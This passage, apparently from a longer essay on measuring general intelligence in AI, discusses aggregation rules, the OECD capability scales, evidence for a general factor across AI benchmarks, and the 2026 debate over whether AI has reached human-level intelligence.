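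A minimum rule is also sensitive to measurement errors. Suppose a system is truly above the median on all ten faculties, but each test has an independent 10% chance of wrongly placing it below. The chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so the system would usually fail a standard it actually meets. The paper recommends that researchers report the uncertainty in each score, which would help people see when this might have happened.

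The result also depends on how one groups the tasks. The framework needs a single score for each faculty, and the authors suggest either adding up the task results or using item response theory. If all four of the invented system's tasks belonged to the reasoning faculty and their scores were averaged, a good average would hide its poor score on the visual puzzles. If visual puzzles belonged to perception, the system would fail. One therefore has to choose between averages and minimums within each faculty too.

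Burnell and colleagues illustrate their framework with imaginary systems. They say existing tests leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that many good benchmarks are public, so models may have seen the answers. Researchers need to fill those gaps before they can reliably profile a real system.

The OECD also reports a profile, but it uses descriptions of ability instead of percentiles. Its *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, a trial version, has nine scales: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, and the highest represents full human equivalence. More than 50 experts helped develop the indicators over five years. They placed the AI systems of the time between levels 2 and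 3 on all nine scales.

These ratings cover only what systems can do "accurately and consistently", and the scales include much more than examinations do, so the ratings may seem low for systems that were already winning medals at mathematics competitions. They don't show how many people a system beats, because the levels describe tasks and not the share of adults who can do them. An average of the nine ratings would mean little, because the step from level 2 to level 3 in language may be much larger or smaller than the same step in vision.

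### Does one general ability run through AI models?

A single number would be easier to defend if strength in one ability always came with strength in the others, as it partly does in people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a general ability, which he called *g*, lay behind all of them. Psychologists have confirmed the pattern many times but still disagree about its cause. Some think *g* is a real property of the brain, such as its speed or efficiency. Others think different tests draw on overlapping skills, so that *g* summarises the scores without causing them.

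Researchers measure the pattern by finding the one number per test-taker that accounts for as much of the variation in scores as possible. In people, Krakauer reports, this number typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation. If *n* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the share is

(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

With five tests and a correlation of 0.375, for example, it is 50%.

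Krakauer made the same calculation for 19 AI models, treating each as a test-taker. The five benchmarks covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single score for each model accounted for 90% of the variation in results, which corresponds to an average correlation between benchmarks of about 0.88. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac put the share at 66% across 591 models. By this measure, AI models have a stronger general factor than people.

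There is reason to be cautious about correlations between tests. If children aged 5 to 15 took the same five tests, their scores would be very highly correlated, because the older children would do better on everything. Similarly, the models in Krakauer's study span several years, and the later ones are better at nearly everything. The models also learn from much of the same text, and developers work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks. Krakauer acknowledges all of this. Ilić and Gignac thought their own result reflected achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and skill, more than intelligence.

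Using four of the benchmarks, Krakauer found that the share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that models trained to reason at length had become specialised, improving more on hard mathematics than on general knowledge. But the last group contains only four models. With so few, even unrelated scores on four benchmarks would produce a share of more than half on average, so the fall is very weak evidence of specialisation. Krakauer also says that there are too few data to confirm it.

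Even a strong general factor across models would not justify using one number to compare them with people, because correlations measure whether scores move together, not how high they are. If every model scored 60 points lower on one benchmark, the correlations would be the same. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, and an ability that all models lack cannot affect the general factor.

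A single number is useful for describing people because it allows predictions. Krakauer notes that *g* predicts how people do in education and at work. Someone at the 99th percentile on equations is rarely bad at visual puzzles. If the correlation between the two tests is 0.5, only about one person in 1,300 has a gap as large as the invented system's. An employer who knows a person's score on equations can therefore make a reasonable guess about their visual reasoning. The same guess about an AI system could be badly wrong, because abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines.

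### Is human-level intelligence already here?

In February 2026, four academics at the University of California, San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Their article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), argues that people should judge AI by the standard they apply to one another. We don't expect a person to be perfect, or an expert in everything, before we call them intelligent. Salvaggio (2026) criticises the article in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, and describes it as arguing that language models show enough breadth and depth across many domains.

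This standard requires a system to perform well enough on enough tasks, with no particular ability being essential. The invented system would probably pass. The best argument for such a rule is that stricter ones would exclude most people. Only about one person in 11, for example, would meet a requirement to be above the median on all ten faculties. The rule's weakness is that "enough" has no agreed meaning, so two people could accept the same evidence and rule and still disagree about whether a system passes.

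In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro argue that high scores on many benchmarks are not sufficient evidence of general intelligence, because developers can train models on similar problems and the models may then fail when conditions change slightly. They also want systems to be reliable in unfamiliar situations, to carry what they learn from one field to another and to pursue goals independently. A system must meet these conditions however high its average score is, so their rule is closer to a minimum than to an average.

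They present this as a return to the original meaning of general intelligence and cite Legg and Hutter for it. But Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, is a weighted sum, so an agent can make up for failure in one environment with success in others, and there is no set score at which it becomes generally intelligent. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which Marcus co-wrote, fits their position better because it requires full marks on everything.

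The evidence in the reply is of mixed quality. One study it describes bears directly on reasoning. People and language models judged how reliable news sources were, and they often reached the same verdicts, but people became less confident when the evidence was thin or contradictory, while models tended to stay confident. The reply also cites a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is much less relevant, because economic effects depend on prices, laws and how quickly companies change, as well as on how intelligent the systems are.

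The two sides also disagree about whether behaviour is enough to show intelligence. Chen and colleagues count success in the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a written conversation, as evidence of intelligence. The critics reply that some programs have fooled judges with conversational tricks. The test's difficulty depends on the judge. A casual judge forms a general impression from a few topics, which is like taking an average, while an expert looks for the weakest point, which is like taking the minimum. In either case, a program passes by seeming human. Instantly multiplying two 50-digit numbers would therefore count against it, because almost nobody can do that.

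Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, goes further and rejects comparing outputs altogether. He argues that we know language models work by predicting the next word or part of a word, and that this explains what they do without reference to intelligence. To establish that a system has general intelligence, he wants evidence that its known mechanism cannot fully explain its behaviour. No score could provide that evidence, however the tasks were combined. His requirement seems too strict, because a complete account of how neurons produce human thought would not show that people are unintelligent.

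The demand for reliability is more reasonable, but it should apply to people as well. Most of Griggs and Cox's students solved the drinking-age puzzle, but none solved the abstract version. If an AI system's reasoning doesn't count as general because it fails when a problem changes form, then most of those students' reasoning doesn't count as general either.
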